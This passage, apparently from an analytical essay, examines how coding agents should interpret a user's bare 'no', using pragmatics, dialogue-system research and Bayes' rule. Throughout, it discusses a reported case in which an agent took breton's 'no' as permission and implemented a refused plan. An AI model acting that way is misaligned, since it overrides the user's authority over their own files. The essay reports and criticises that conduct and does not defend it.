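None of this means that agents should stick to literal meanings. In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) tested whether language models can recognise what users imply and whether people prefer replies that take it into account. They wrote 30 prompts, ten for each of three implied purposes: seeking information, seeking direction (such as "I don't know how to start this assignment"), and expressing a feeling or opinion.

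In the first experiment, 51 people and five models sorted 30 prompts by purpose. GPT-4o chose the most common human label for 26 prompts and GPT-4 for 22. The three weaker models matched it on 10 to 16, and guessing would match it on 10. All five models are now old, so the human result is more lasting. It shows that there was often no single implied purpose for a model to find. Two people chosen at random agreed about a prompt only 61% of the time, and only 43% of people chose the most common label for the most disputed prompt.

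In the second experiment, 84 people rated models' replies from 1 to 5 for relevance and quality. For some replies, the researchers gave the models only the prompt. For others, they also included the kind of purpose the prompt had. People rated the replies written with that extra information higher on both scales. For prompts in which users sought direction, the gain was about 0.25 points for relevance and 0.4 for quality.

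In the third experiment, 29 people chose between informed and uninformed replies to the same prompt, and they preferred the informed one in 196 of 290 choices (67.6%). That figure doesn't measure how often people would prefer informed replies in general, because Hota and Jokinen drew the ten pairs from cases where the earlier ratings had differed sharply.

These results support designing models to look beyond literal wording, but they are much weaker evidence for the action view. In the experiments on replies, the researchers supplied the purpose, so the ratings show that people like replies based on a correct guess, but not how well models guess unaided. The models produced only text, so a bad guess could waste a reader's time but couldn't alter a file. For a third of the prompts, the fitting response was mainly to acknowledge how the person felt, so recognising an implied purpose can mean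 doing less.

An agent that understands implicature well would pick up refusals that users never spell out, as well as unstated requests. Hota and Jokinen illustrate implicature with someone who answers an invitation with "I have a lot of work to do". They warn that systems which infer unstated meaning may over-interpret ambiguous messages, and they call for research on when a model should ask for clarification instead.

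*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) tests how well models understand questions that may not be simple questions, and its main finding is that models over-interpret them. Each item keeps the wording of a question fixed and varies the situation. For example, "Don't you feel cold?" means one thing when a timid guest asks a host who is sitting beside an open, draughty window, and could mean another when a parent asks a child without a coat. The model chooses among five possible meanings, and the correct answer is one that at least four out of five human judges selected.

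People did much better than the models on the 400 hardest items. They averaged 88%, while the best of the twelve models, OpenAI's o3, scored 67%. The paper's introduction gives different figures for what appears to be the same comparison, with people at 89% and GPT-4o as the best model at 76%.

Models often chose stronger meanings than the situation supported. In one item, a parent who had ignored a child's request for louder music asks, with a sheepish expression, "Could you please turn down the volume?" People took this as a request to turn it down. Because of the parent's sheepish expression, one model interpreted it as an apology for not considering the child's love of music.

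breton's agent made a similar mistake when it treated a routine notice about the mode as confirmation that "no" meant "yes". The comparison has limits, because *DRInQ* tests questions and contains no bare answers to a model's own question. It does show that a model can go wrong by reading too much into a detail as well as by being too literal.

Arai and Ren tried to correct this with instructions. In one version, they told models not to infer anything from a detail unless it was clearly relevant to the act of asking the question. In another, they had models consider the literal question, then the context, and only then the intended meaning. On the full set of items, such instructions raised the score of GPT-5 nano, a small model, from 41% to as much as 73%. They had little or no effect on larger models.

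## What does a user's "no" do?

A "no" can cancel an implicature, and it also changes what the other party may do next. Caponetto (2023), in *The pragmatic structure of refusal*, argues that a refusal is always a reply to an earlier move, such as an offer, invitation or request, that leaves the decision to the person addressed. A general's command doesn't leave the decision to the private, so a private who says "No, I won't do that" is announcing disobedience rather than refusing in Caponetto's strict sense.

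The agent's question to breton, "Shall I implement it?", left the decision open. On Caponetto's account, making an offer creates a conditional obligation. If I offer you money, I owe it to you only once you accept, and if you refuse, the obligation never takes effect. Even if software can't have obligations, an agent should follow the same pattern after asking. It should build if the user says "yes", and after a "no" it has nothing to carry out.

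Caponetto also distinguishes several acts that people perform with the word "no". Anyone can turn down an offer or invitation addressed to them, but to refuse a request for permission, they also need authority over the thing requested. If Matt asks to borrow a laptop from Clare's desk, her "no" is a proper refusal only if the laptop is hers to lend. The agent's question was both an offer of work and a request for permission to change breton's files. Because breton was the person addressed and owned the application, breton could both turn down the offer and refuse permission. If the files had belonged to a colleague, breton's "no" might not have been a proper refusal of permission, but the agent still wouldn't have had permission, because nobody entitled to give it had done so.

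### Four readings of a bare "no"

A bare "no" gives no reason and sets no time limit. There are at least four things a user might mean by it.

| Reading | What would support it | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Do not implement this | The plain sense of the question; "no, I've gone off the idea"; a change of subject | Leave the files alone, acknowledge the answer and wait |
| Not yet | "No, after the release"; signs that the user or a colleague is still reviewing the plan | Keep the plan, change nothing and wait for the user |
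| Not this version | "No, use the existing database"; earlier objections to part of the plan | Revise the plan, or ask what to revise, then ask again before building |
| Do not ask me | "No need to ask"; a standing instruction to proceed; earlier complaints about being asked | Stop asking, and proceed only if the user has already told it to do this work |

The first three readings call for different next steps, but under any of them the agent must not implement the plan now, so it can stop before it knows which one is right. It could reply, "All right, I won't. Would you like me to change the plan?" and let the user explain or move on.

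breton's model chose the fourth reading, which combines a complaint about the question with permission to go ahead. The complaint doesn't imply the permission, since someone who says "don't ask me" may want the agent to drop the subject altogether. A user who wants the work done and resents being asked also has an obvious reply available, which is "yes". That would start the work at once. To interpret "no" as "go ahead", the agent has to suppose that the user had two short answers to choose from and picked the one that normally stops the work.

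### Taking back an earlier request

Users often ask for a feature and then decide against it. Caponetto, in *Actually, Scratch That!*, distinguishes three ways in which people undo things they have done with words:

- **Annulment** recognises that an act never took effect, as when a couple discover that a fake priest conducted their wedding.
- **Retraction** ends the effects of an act that was valid. Al Gore conceded the American presidential election of 2000 to George W. Bush, then withdrew the concession as the count in Florida tightened.
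- **Amendment** changes what a speaker said or how forcefully. A witness at O. J. Simpson's trial first said that a woman "clung on to me", then corrected this to "she collapsed on me".

All three can happen in a coding session. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a login page, then realises that the open project doesn't have one. The request was void from the start, so the user can annul it. The same goes for a permission that a user seems to have granted by pressing the wrong key. A user who asks for a drop-down menu and then writes "no, make it a checkbox" has amended the request, and the agent should build the checkbox.

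Caponetto holds that people can retract only their own acts, whereas a refusal responds to someone else's. What a "no" undoes therefore depends on what the user had asked for. Because breton had asked for a plan and received it, there was no outstanding request to retract, and the "no" only turned down the agent's new proposal.

Suppose instead that a user types "Add a search page", and the agent replies with a plan and asks whether to implement it. If the user answers "no", the natural interpretation is that they have withdrawn the request, or at least suspended it until the plan changes. A defender of the action view could say that the request survives because the user never wrote "I take that back". But the user has refused the same work they requested, after seeing what it involves.

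Retracting a request to an agent should also be easy. Caponetto argues that people who take back a promise usually owe an explanation, but people who take back an order generally don't. A boss who cancels a copying job when it is nearly finished may annoy the employee, but the order is still cancelled. A user also doesn't need the agent's agreement to withdraw an instruction, unlike a knight who needs the Queen to release him from an oath of loyalty.

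The main limit on a user's "no" is that it may come too late. Nobody can retract an order that someone has already carried out, and retracting an order ends only the obligations and permissions it created, not its practical consequences. If a user types "no" halfway through a change, the agent should stop, but the files it has already edited stay edited. Restoring them is a separate task, which the agent can offer to do but shouldn't assume the user wants, because the user may prefer to keep the half that works.

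Caponetto also observes that a speaker can cancel an order and add, without contradiction, that they would still like the hearer to do the thing. The hearer is then free not to do it. Likewise, a user can withdraw a request for a search page they still want, perhaps because the budget has run out. Even if an agent correctly works out that the user would like the page, the request remains withdrawn.

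### Is a misread refusal still a refusal?

If a refusal needs uptake, meaning that the hearer must recognise it as a refusal, breton's may have failed when the model took it for permission. Philosophers have debated whether refusal needs uptake in the much graver context of sex. In *Speech acts and unspeakable acts* (1993) and later work with Jennifer Hornsby, Rae Langton argued that pornography can silence women. McGowan summarises the argument in *On Silencing and Sexual Refusal* (2009). Some pornography depicts women who say "no" without meaning to refuse, and men who watch it may come to believe that real women do the same. If such a man doesn't recognise that a woman who says "no" intends to refuse, then on this view she hasn't succeeded in refusing.

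An unwanted code change is trivial compared with rape, and only the logical question applies to both. Langton (2026), in *Directive and Empowering Rules for Free Speech*, suggests thinking of silence as the lack of a power, like the legal power to make a will. Someone whose will doesn't meet the legal conditions hasn't broken a rule, but the document has no effect. By analogy, a user whose agent treats "no" as "yes" can type "no" and still lack the power to refuse.

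In a 1995 reply to Langton, Daniel Jacobson criticised the claim that refusal depends on uptake. Bird (2002) also criticised it in *Illocutionary Silencing*, holding that a person can refuse even if the hearer doesn't realise it. Mikkola (2011) defends Hornsby and Langton against Bird in *Illocution, silencing and the act of refusal*.

McGowan offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Some speech acts only communicate a message, and these succeed as soon as the hearer recognises the speaker's intention. Others need something more, such as authority. An employee can't order the boss to grant a pay rise, even if the boss understands perfectly, because the employee has no authority to give that order. McGowan places refusals in this second group, since they exercise authority over what someone else may do. Such acts may succeed even when communication fails. When a police officer signals a driver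 to pull over, the driver arguably has to stop even if he doesn't understand the signal. McGowan takes Langton and Hornsby to be concerned with communicating a refusal, which does require the hearer to recognise the speaker's intention. A woman can therefore fail to communicate her refusal and still, in another sense, have refused.

None of these positions gives breton's agent a defence. If Langton and Hornsby are right, breton tried to refuse and failed, but the agent had asked for agreement, and a failed refusal isn't agreement. If Jacobson and Bird are right, the refusal was complete when breton sent it, and the agent acted against it. McGowan's account allows the same conclusion and places the fault in communication.

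*Whose Uptake Matters?* (Harrison and Tanter, 2024) discusses a more radical view that would help the agent. On "constitution theories", the addressee's uptake largely determines which speech act the speaker performs. Harrison and Tanter note that this seems to have troubling results for sexual refusal. Applied strictly to breton's session, such a theory could imply that breton gave permission because the model interpreted the reply that way. The agent's own mistake would then have created the permission it needed. Language models also vary from run to run, so the same "no" in the same conversation could be a refusal in one run and permission in another.

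A milder version of the problem affects retraction. Caponetto says a retraction works only if the relevant audience recognises it, so a request could stay in force because the agent misunderstood the user's attempt to withdraw it. For software, it would be better to ask what a competent reader of the conversation would take the user to have done. The user would still have to express the refusal, because the agent can't detect an unstated decision, but the agent's misunderstanding wouldn't keep the request in force.

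McGowan describes two other ways a hearer can go wrong. In one, the hearer realises that the speaker is trying to refuse but wrongly believes they aren't entitled to, like an employer who assumes that staff can't turn down overtime. In the other, the hearer recognises both the refusal and the speaker's right to make it, and goes ahead anyway. An agent could fail in either way. It might understand "no" but treat a setting or an old line in a configuration file as outranking the user, or it might recognise the user's right to refuse but continue because finishing the task has become its overriding aim. Better language comprehension wouldn't fix either failure. breton's case looks more like a simple misreading, because the model's reasoning shows no doubt about breton's right to decide.

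### How people usually refuse

Research on ordinary conversation gives the model's suspicion a little support, because people rarely say "no" and leave it at that. Kitzinger and Frith (1999), in *Just say no?*, draw on conversation analysis, the close study of recorded talk, to criticise courses that teach young women to refuse sex with a plain "no". They report that people tend to accept invitations immediately and simply, sometimes before the other person has finished speaking. Refusals usually contain some of these features:

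- a delay, such as a pause or an audible breath
- a preface such as "well" or "uh"
- a softener, such as a compliment, an apology or an alternative
- a reason, usually that the speaker is unable to accept

In one recording, Mark invites Jane to dinner on Saturday. She pauses for four-tenths of a second, says "well", and then tells him "it'd be great but we promised Carol already". She never says "no". Kitzinger and Frith also cite a study of more than 100 requests by four-year-olds in Aberdeen, in which even parents often refused their children without saying "no".

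A bare "no" is therefore unusual enough that a listener would wonder why it came without an apology or explanation. Kitzinger and Frith report that people often find an immediate, unexplained "no" rude or hostile, so the listener would naturally infer that the speaker is annoyed or in a hurry. That might justify a tactful reply or a question about what went wrong, but it gives no reason to think that the speaker has agreed.

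The inference is also weaker when the listener is a machine. The young women Kitzinger and Frith interviewed softened their refusals largely to spare the other person's feelings and to avoid seeming arrogant. A bare "no" that would be startling at a dinner table is ordinary with a coding agent, because few programmers worry about hurting its feelings and a yes/no question in a text box invites a one-word answer.

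The same research shows that listeners need very little to recognise a refusal. A pause of about two-tenths of a second after an invitation can lead the person who made it to expect a rejection and improve the offer. Listeners can also hear reluctance in a weak "yes". In one recording, A asks B to telephone someone that night, B says "yeah", and after a short pause A says "please", as though B had declined. Kitzinger and Frith accept that "no" may sometimes mean "yes", but they conclude that men who claim not to understand ordinary indirect refusals are implausible, since these men use the same forms themselves.

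An agent should therefore treat "Hmm, I might do this one myself" and "Nice plan, but we're about to ship" as refusals, even though neither contains the word "no". Two of the four readings can also be hard to tell apart. Several of the young women recommended "not ready yet" or "maybe sometime in the future" as a gentle way of refusing altogether. A user who writes "maybe later" may likewise mean "never", so an agent shouldn't assume that the user has agreed and only the date is undecided.

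Kitzinger and Frith's own evidence comes from focus groups in which 58 female school and university students talked about refusing. The recordings of actual refusals come from other researchers and include no sexual refusals. They are also recordings of speech, in which even a pause of a fraction of a second means something. A programmer who takes ten minutes to answer an agent may just be away from the keyboard. The findings about softeners and reasons are therefore more likely to apply to typed messages than the findings about timing.

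### How far a "no" reaches, and for how long

The scope of a refusal depends largely on the question it answers. In "Shall I implement it?", "it" meant the plan, so breton's "no" covered the whole plan. If the agent had then carried out only the first two steps, it would still have been doing something breton had refused. The "no" didn't cover the rest of the session, so if breton had next asked for an unrelated bug fix, the agent should have made it.

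The narrower the question, the less a "no" rules out. A user who answers "no" to "May I edit the settings file?" has ruled out that edit but may be happy for the other work to continue. The user presumably objects to the change itself rather than to one way of making it, so an agent that then alters the same file through a shell command has ignored the answer.

A refusal can also end a standing arrangement. Caponetto describes an intern, James, whose boss asks him for coffee every morning. One day he says "No" before she has spoken. Caponetto treats this as a reply to her habitual request, which both had come to take for granted, and says that it removes the expectation that he will agree. James may still agree to fetch coffee in future, but his boss now has to ask. Similarly, if a user approves ten plans in a row and rejects the eleventh, the agent can no longer assume that the user will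 approve the twelfth.

This also covers harnesses in which a mode switch means "go ahead" by prior arrangement. Caponetto describes a crowd in Edinburgh singing "Auld Lang Syne" at New Year, when everyone is expected to join hands. By singing along, Jason has tacitly agreed to take his neighbours' hands, but he can withdraw his agreement by pulling his own away and shaking his head. A user who switches to build mode under such an arrangement has agreed to the work in much the same way, and can withdraw just as easily by saying "no".

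After saying no, a user can change their mind at any time. In *Actually, Scratch That!*, a doctor tells her secretary to reschedule an appointment, cancels the instruction, then gives it again. By cancelling, she gave up her claim to have the appointment moved that time, but she kept the authority to ask again. A user who turned down the search page on Monday can type "Go ahead with the search page" on Tuesday, and the agent then has a new request to act on.

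The agent has less freedom to bring the matter up because, as Caponetto points out, a request or an invitation presses the other person towards accepting. An agent that keeps repeating a question adds pressure without adding information. It may reasonably ask once whether the user wants a different version. After that, it needs a new reason to ask, such as the user returning to the feature, the end of a delay the user had mentioned, or the discovery that the plan would have closed a security hole. Even then, it may only ask, and the earlier "no" stands until the user answers.

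In a new session, the model may no longer have the conversation in which the user refused, so it could propose the same plan again. The missing record doesn't mean the user has changed their mind. Someone who wants a refusal to carry over should put it in a file that the agent reads at the start of each session.

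## How have dialogue systems inferred what a user wants?

In the 1970s, before language models, computer scientists began writing programs to infer what a user wants. They had to spell out every step of the inference, so their work shows what a program can infer from being called and what it has to learn from what the user then says.

People can use the same sentence for different purposes. Blaylock (2001), in *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue*, reviews research on how dialogue systems infer what a user wants and imagines someone asking a robot, "Do you have a watch?" If the person has just looked at their bare wrist, they want the time. If they are arguing with a friend about what watches robots wear, they want to know the make. If they are trapped in a burning room and collecting parts for an escape device, they want to know whether the robot has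 a watch, and "Yes" is the right answer.

Choosing between these answers takes plan recognition, the inference of a person's goals and plans from their actions. Blaylock distinguishes intended recognition, in which the person wants others to understand their plan, from keyhole recognition, in which they don't know or don't care that anyone is drawing conclusions. Understanding a user who types "no" in answer to a question is intended recognition, because the user wants the agent to understand. But a user who presses Tab to change mode may be thinking only about the software's settings, so an agent that infers a wish from the keypress may be doing keyhole recognition.

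### Speech acts as steps in a plan

Cohen and Perrault (1979), in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, treat speech acts as actions that a planning program can reason about like any others. Each action has effects, and preconditions that must hold before anyone can perform it. In one example, the program's goal is for John to leave a room. John can leave only if he is in the room and wants to go. The program plans a request if its model of John doesn't show that he already wants to go.

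To make a request, the speaker must believe that the hearer can do the act, believe that the hearer thinks so too, and want to make the request. The effect, in the paper's notation, is HEARER BELIEVE SPEAKER BELIEVE SPEAKER WANT ACT, which means the hearer now thinks the speaker wants the act done. This alone doesn't get the act done, because a speaker can't directly control what a hearer wants. The plan needs a further step, in which learning of the wish makes the hearer, John, want to go.

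Cohen and Perrault admit that they trivialise this step, since their hearers adopt any wish they learn of. John is therefore a perfectly compliant assistant, but even he acts on what he believes the speaker wants. "I want you to leave" makes him believe that the speaker wants him to leave as effectively as a request does, so "I don't want you to leave" should make him believe the opposite. In their logic, no one can hold contradictory beliefs, so if John hears both sentences, he has to drop one belief, and it makes sense to drop the older one.

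The model covers only requesting, informing and asking, and leaves out obligations. A program built this way could represent that a user doesn't want a change, but not that the user has refused permission for it.

Cohen and Perrault note in a footnote to their paper that people need a communication link before they can tell each other anything, which may mean telephoning someone or going to where they are. They suggest that this precondition applies to any speech act, so it doesn't belong in the definition of a particular one. Opening a session with an AI agent creates such a link. A user needs it to request a change, ask a question or turn a change down, so opening a session doesn't show which of these the user will do.

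The planning rules also show what a question implies about the asker. A planner that needs to know whether something is true, and doesn't know, adopts the goal of finding out. *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence* (Perrault, Allen and Cohen, 1978) adds that a program planning a yes/no question must be able to represent that the other person knows the answer without representing what the answer is. This gives a formal basis to christoff12's point that an agent that asks must be ready for either answer.

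### The clerk at the railway station

The same researchers also worked backwards, from an utterance to the plan behind it. James Allen studied transcripts of conversations at an information booth in a Toronto railway station and wrote a program to simulate the clerk. The clerk assumes that passengers want either to board a train or to meet one. When a passenger says "The 3:15 train to Windsor?", Perrault and colleagues have the clerk reason as follows:

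1. The passenger is asking about a train to Windsor, and 3:15 is its departure or arrival time.
2. Only departing trains have destinations other than Toronto, so the passenger wants to board.
3. A passenger who wants to board must know when and where the train leaves.
4. This one knows the time but probably not the place, which is an obstacle to the plan.
5. The clerk removes the obstacle by saying "Gate 8".

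The answer is right even though the passenger never mentioned a gate. People hope for this kind of help from an agent, and a strictly literal program couldn't provide it.

"When is the Windsor train?" is harder, because the passenger might be taking a train to Windsor or meeting one from there. The clerk therefore asks, "The train to Windsor?" If the passenger says "yes", the clerk gives the departure time. A "no" would be just as useful, because the clerk expects exactly two plans and a bare "no" to one supports the conclusion that the passenger is meeting a train. "Shall I implement it?" doesn't offer a choice between two pieces of work, since one possible outcome is leaving the code alone. Some commenters in breton's thread nonetheless assumed that every "no" must support a positive conclusion about an alternative.

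Perrault and Allen's *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* gives rules for inferring what a speaker wants. One is that if someone wants to do an act, it is plausible that they want its effects. Several rules may apply at once and none guarantees a true conclusion, so the program has to rate how plausible each result is. Blaylock describes another of Allen's rules, that a person who wants to know whether something is true may want it to be true or may want it to be false.

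Perrault and Allen also distinguish helping someone from doing what they asked. A customer asks a shop assistant where the steaks are, and the assistant replies "How many do you want?" The assistant has inferred that the customer wants steaks and has decided to fetch them. The customer may welcome this but hasn't necessarily requested it, and may have meant to get them in person. If the customer says "No, I'll get them", the assistant can't cite a request as a reason to fetch them anyway. Similarly, an AI agent that correctly guesses a user's goal and starts work may be doing something the user didn't request.

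### Several plans behind one invocation

The method reveals almost nothing specific about what the user wants when a session is empty. The user has created a communication link, so they probably want to communicate. A request for a plan gives the agent more evidence. Suppose a user types "Draft a plan for a search page" and the agent drafts one. Several larger plans would explain the request, and the obstacle the user faces after getting the draft is different in each.

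| What the user may be trying to do | What they still lack | Help that would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Have the agent build the page | The page itself | Implementing the plan |
| Decide whether the page is worth having | An idea of the cost | An estimate of the work |
| Build it themselves | Details of the hard parts | A fuller explanation |
| Get a colleague's approval | Something the colleague can read | A short summary |

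Only the top row calls for changes to the code. People often ask coding agents for plans they want carried out, so an agent may reasonably rate this row the most likely. That makes "Shall I implement it?" a good question. If the user answers "no", the agent can rule out the top row, at least for now. The other three rows remain likely explanations of why the user wanted a plan, so the agent can make sense of the earlier request without reinterpreting the "no".

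The result depends on which plans the program expects. A clerk who considered only departures would misdirect someone meeting a relative. An agent that expects every user to want code changed may interpret even a refusal as a request to change it. This would explain why breton's model looked for an instruction to proceed in the word "no", though we can't confirm this from its reasoning trace.

People handle such conflicts by changing their guess. Blaylock reports experiments from the 1970s in which researchers described a sequence of actions and asked people at intervals what the actor was trying to do. People usually gave a single hypothesis, sometimes a vague one such as "John is getting something to eat", and proposed a new one when later actions contradicted it. Many dialogue programs could not revise their guesses, because their designers assumed the earlier ones were correct. breton's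 model did worse by changing the evidence instead of its guess.

Blaylock also notes that by 2001 the field had not worked out how to tell whether a user wants an action done now or only added to a plan for later. Some earlier researchers had distinguished utterances that explore a course of action from those that try to execute one. Separate plan and build modes let the user mark part of this distinction by hand, but they don't show whether a user in build mode has finished exploring.

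### How to check a puzzling "no"

Inference can fail, so people check that they understand each other as they talk, a process psychologists call grounding. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, argue that an utterance contributes to a conversation only if speaker and listener both come to believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". The speaker presents an utterance, and the listener accepts it by giving evidence of having understood.

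Often the next turn supplies that evidence. In an example from *Grounding in communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991), a woman answers "no" to a question about a car, and by starting her answer she shows that she has understood the question. breton's "no" gave the agent the same evidence. It was also an expected kind of reply, because Clark and Schaefer list acceptance and rejection as the standard responses to an offer or a proposal.

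The agent then had to show that it had understood the answer. Clark and Schaefer rank the available evidence roughly from weakest to strongest:

- continuing to pay attention
- starting a relevant next contribution
- acknowledging, as with "uh huh"
- demonstrating understanding, for instance with a paraphrase
- repeating the words verbatim

Repetition works well for telephone numbers and library codes, where only the words matter. It is less useful for a one-word refusal. breton's model correctly repeated the "no" in its reasoning but still misunderstood it. A paraphrase such as "I'll leave the code as it is" would have shown breton how the model had understood the answer, and breton could have corrected a misreading at once.

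If an agent doesn't say how it understood a request, the user has to judge from its next action. That works in conversation, where a mistaken reply takes only a few seconds to correct. In one of the recordings, B asks who evaluates a property and A names the building society's surveyor. B replies, "no, I meant who decides what price it'll go on the market", and A answers the question B meant. With a coding agent, the user might not discover the misunderstanding until the files have changed. Clark and Schaefer expect people to require more evidence of understanding when the purpose is more demanding, which supports having the agent give a paraphrase before it makes any edit that a refusal might cover.

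B's correction also shows that a "no" can reject someone's interpretation instead of answering a question. This is the closest everyday parallel to the model's theory that breton was objecting to being asked. But B goes on to give the right interpretation, while breton's message contained nothing after the "no".

Sometimes a "no" is puzzling, such as when the user has already typed "just build it" three times. The agent can then open what Clark and Schaefer call a side sequence, a short exchange that settles a doubt before the main one resumes. In their example, A asks what to do about "this boy", B asks "Duveen?", and A confirms the name before B answers. The agent could ask, "Do you want me to build it now, or leave it?" This is better than "So you don't want me to build it?", because a "no" to that question would also be ambiguous. The agent should change nothing until the doubt is settled.

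Too many checks are a nuisance, and Blaylock warns that they can disrupt a dialogue. The review describes a useful limit on them. Peter van Beek and Robin Cohen proposed that a system needn't resolve an ambiguity if its response would be the same either way. An agent that can't tell "not yet" from "not at all" therefore needn't ask, since it should leave the files alone in either case.

### Being addressed and being asked

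Spoken systems must first determine whether someone is talking to them. *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2013; first presented in 2000) describes Quartet, an architecture that assesses a conversation at four levels. Each level has a counterpart in a coding session.

| Level | What has to go right | In breton's session |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | The listener is attending to the speaker | The model received breton's message |
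| Signal | The listener identifies what the speaker presented | The word "no" arrived intact |
| Intention | The listener works out what the speaker means | The model took "no" as permission |
| Conversation | The listener takes up the activity the speaker proposes | The model implemented the plan |

Quartet estimates the levels separately, so a success at one doesn't count as a success at another. It has a state called "signal but no channel" for speech that the microphone picks up but that the speaker meant for someone else. To detect this, it tracks the user's attention, using a camera to estimate whether they are looking at the screen. It can also match a repair to the level that failed, for example by asking "I'm not sure if I heard you correctly; did you want a shuttle?"

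The breakdown in breton's session occurred at the intention level, while the channel and the signal worked perfectly. An invocation is good evidence about the channel, but using it to determine the user's intention would undo the separation between those levels in Paek and Horvitz's design.

*Models for Multiparty Engagement in Open-World Dialog* (Bohus and Horvitz, 2009) later modelled the start of an interaction in more detail. Bohus and Horvitz built a kiosk with an animated head that played a trivia game with people who came up to it. For each person, the system tracked whether they were engaged with it, whether they intended to be, and what they were doing to start, continue or end the engagement. Someone waiting in line, for example, might intend to engage before doing anything to start. *Learning to Predict Engagement with a Spoken Dialog System in Open-World Settings* (Bohus and Horvitz,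 2009) showed that a system could learn to predict this intention from images of people approaching.

Bohus and Horvitz's engagement model keeps a person's goals in a separate variable. It also counts "maintain" as an action, by which a person stays in the interaction. The model can therefore account for a user who replies "no" when silence might have been enough. A user who declines a plan but keeps the session open is maintaining the engagement while rejecting the proposal.

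This is a precedent for the availability view, because the designers treated being addressed and being asked as different facts. The precedent is only partial, since the same behaviour can be evidence of both. Bohus and Horvitz list an opening remark such as "Come here!", which is also a request, among the signs that someone is engaging. A kiosk that offers only a trivia game can also guess fairly safely what someone who walks up wants, whereas an agent that can plan, explain, edit and delete can infer much less from being called.

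Bohus and Horvitz note that simpler systems can usually assume that the user is engaged. Someone who phones an automated service is engaged once the call connects, and someone who holds down a push-to-talk button has shown that they are speaking to the device. Opening a coding session shows engagement in the same way as making the call. Saying a wake word shows that the user is addressing a smart speaker. Some devices also try to classify whether speech is directed at them, which Quartet did by following the user's gaze.

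All these methods can produce accidental activations. A smart speaker may start listening because a television character said something that sounds like its wake word. That activation isn't evidence of any wish, and whatever the device hears next may not be meant for it. If the device asks a question by mistake and the owner says "no", it should stop. The activation shouldn't outweigh the refusal, because it is the least reliable part of the exchange. In a coding agent, a more likely accident is a mistaken keypress that changes the mode.

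### From dialogue states to language models

Older systems kept an explicit record of where a conversation stood. Blaylock designed a plan recogniser for TRIPS, a dialogue system at the University of Rochester that its developers were adapting to help users respond to emergency calls. For a rescue from a shopping mall, the system might store four expected actions: send an ambulance to the mall, pick the person up, drive to a hospital and drop them off. As the user and the system settled each one, the program moved it to a list of agreed actions.

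A record like this makes it easy to check whether an action has been approved or is only likely. A coding agent that kept such lists could include "implement the plan" among the expected actions while it waited for an answer, and keep it off the agreed list if the user said no. TRIPS also had one component interpret what the user had said, with help from the plan recogniser, and another decide whether to carry out the request, postpone it or do something else.

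These systems were narrow in scope. According to Blaylock, researchers had typically tested plan recognition in domains with fewer than a hundred goals, and building plan libraries by hand was slow. Allen's station program handled only single utterances. None of these systems could have handled the range of things people now type to a coding agent.

Language models removed most of that limit by interpreting requests within the text they process and generate. The conversation serves as the record, and the model infers the user's intent from it anew for each reply. This lets it interpret requests that no designer foresaw. But unless someone adds one, the system has no separate slot for recording that the user has declined. The model can interpret the refusal, reinterpret it and issue the tool call in the same stretch of generated text.

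Harnesses still keep some explicit state, but the result can be lopsided. In breton's case, OpenCode recorded the mode as a setting, while the refusal existed only as one word in the conversation.

Recent research hasn't found a reliable way to make models interpret what users say in stages. Arai and Ren (2026) tested step-by-step instructions that resemble the station clerk's reasoning, but these hardly helped larger models. Hota and Jokinen (2025) left open the question of when a model should ask instead of guessing, which the clerk also faced over the Windsor train.

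A system can also use a guess about what the user wants to offer advice instead of doing the task itself. Blaylock describes WIZARD, a help program from 1983 that monitored the commands people typed on a VAX/VMS computer. When someone copied a file and then deleted the original, WIZARD inferred that they wanted to rename it and suggested the quicker command. The user could ignore the advice, and a wrong guess didn't change their files.

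## How much should an invocation weigh against a refusal?

When a user asks an agent for a plan and then says "no" to implementing it, the invocation is some evidence that they want the change, and the refusal is evidence that they don't. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, shows how to combine the two.

The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 0.9/0.1, or 9. The rule is then:

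odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

The numbers in this example are illustrative guesses. Before the user answers, the agent infers from the invocation a 90% chance that they want the plan implemented. A user who wants it says "no" 2% of the time, by mistake or sarcastically. A user who doesn't want it says "no" 60% of the time, and otherwise says something else or nothing. A "no" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.02/0.60, or 1/30, which lowers the odds that the user wants the plan implemented from 9 to 0.3, or a probability of about 23%.

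For the user to be more likely than not to want the plan implemented after saying "no", the agent's initial probability would have to exceed about 0.97. Other changes to the example also matter less than one might expect:

| Change to the example | Odds after "no" | Probability that the user wants it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.23 |
| The agent starts at 0.5 instead of 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Users who want the plan say "no" 10% of the time | 1.5 | 0.60 |
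| Users who don't want it say "no" only 20% of the time | 0.9 | 0.47 |

Someone who holds the availability view might start with a 0.5 probability that the user wants the plan implemented, and someone who holds the action view with 0.9. Their final probabilities are 0.03 and 0.23, so on either view the user probably doesn't want it implemented. The last row allows for BosunoB and singron's argument that people who want nothing done would usually stay silent. Even if most of them did, a "no" would still be ten times as likely from someone who didn't want the work as from someone who did.

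### Why a user who wants the work rarely says "no"

The likelihoods in the example depend on how people choose their words. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting pragmatic reasoning in language games*, model a speaker who rationally picks informative words and a listener who applies Bayes' rule to those choices. This approach became the rational speech act framework, which *Practical introduction to RSA* (2021) describes as speakers and listeners reasoning recursively about each other.

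Imagine a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. Someone says "blue", which is true of two of them. A speaker who meant the blue circle could have said "circle", which is true of only one. In the model, speakers choose among the true words, favouring those that fit fewer objects. They would say "blue" one time in three if they meant the blue circle, and one time in two if they meant the blue square. If both were equally likely beforehand, the listener should now think the blue square is 60% likely.

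Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people in the United States, who bet on which word a speaker would use or which object a speaker meant. Its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the bets about words and at 0.99 with the bets about objects.

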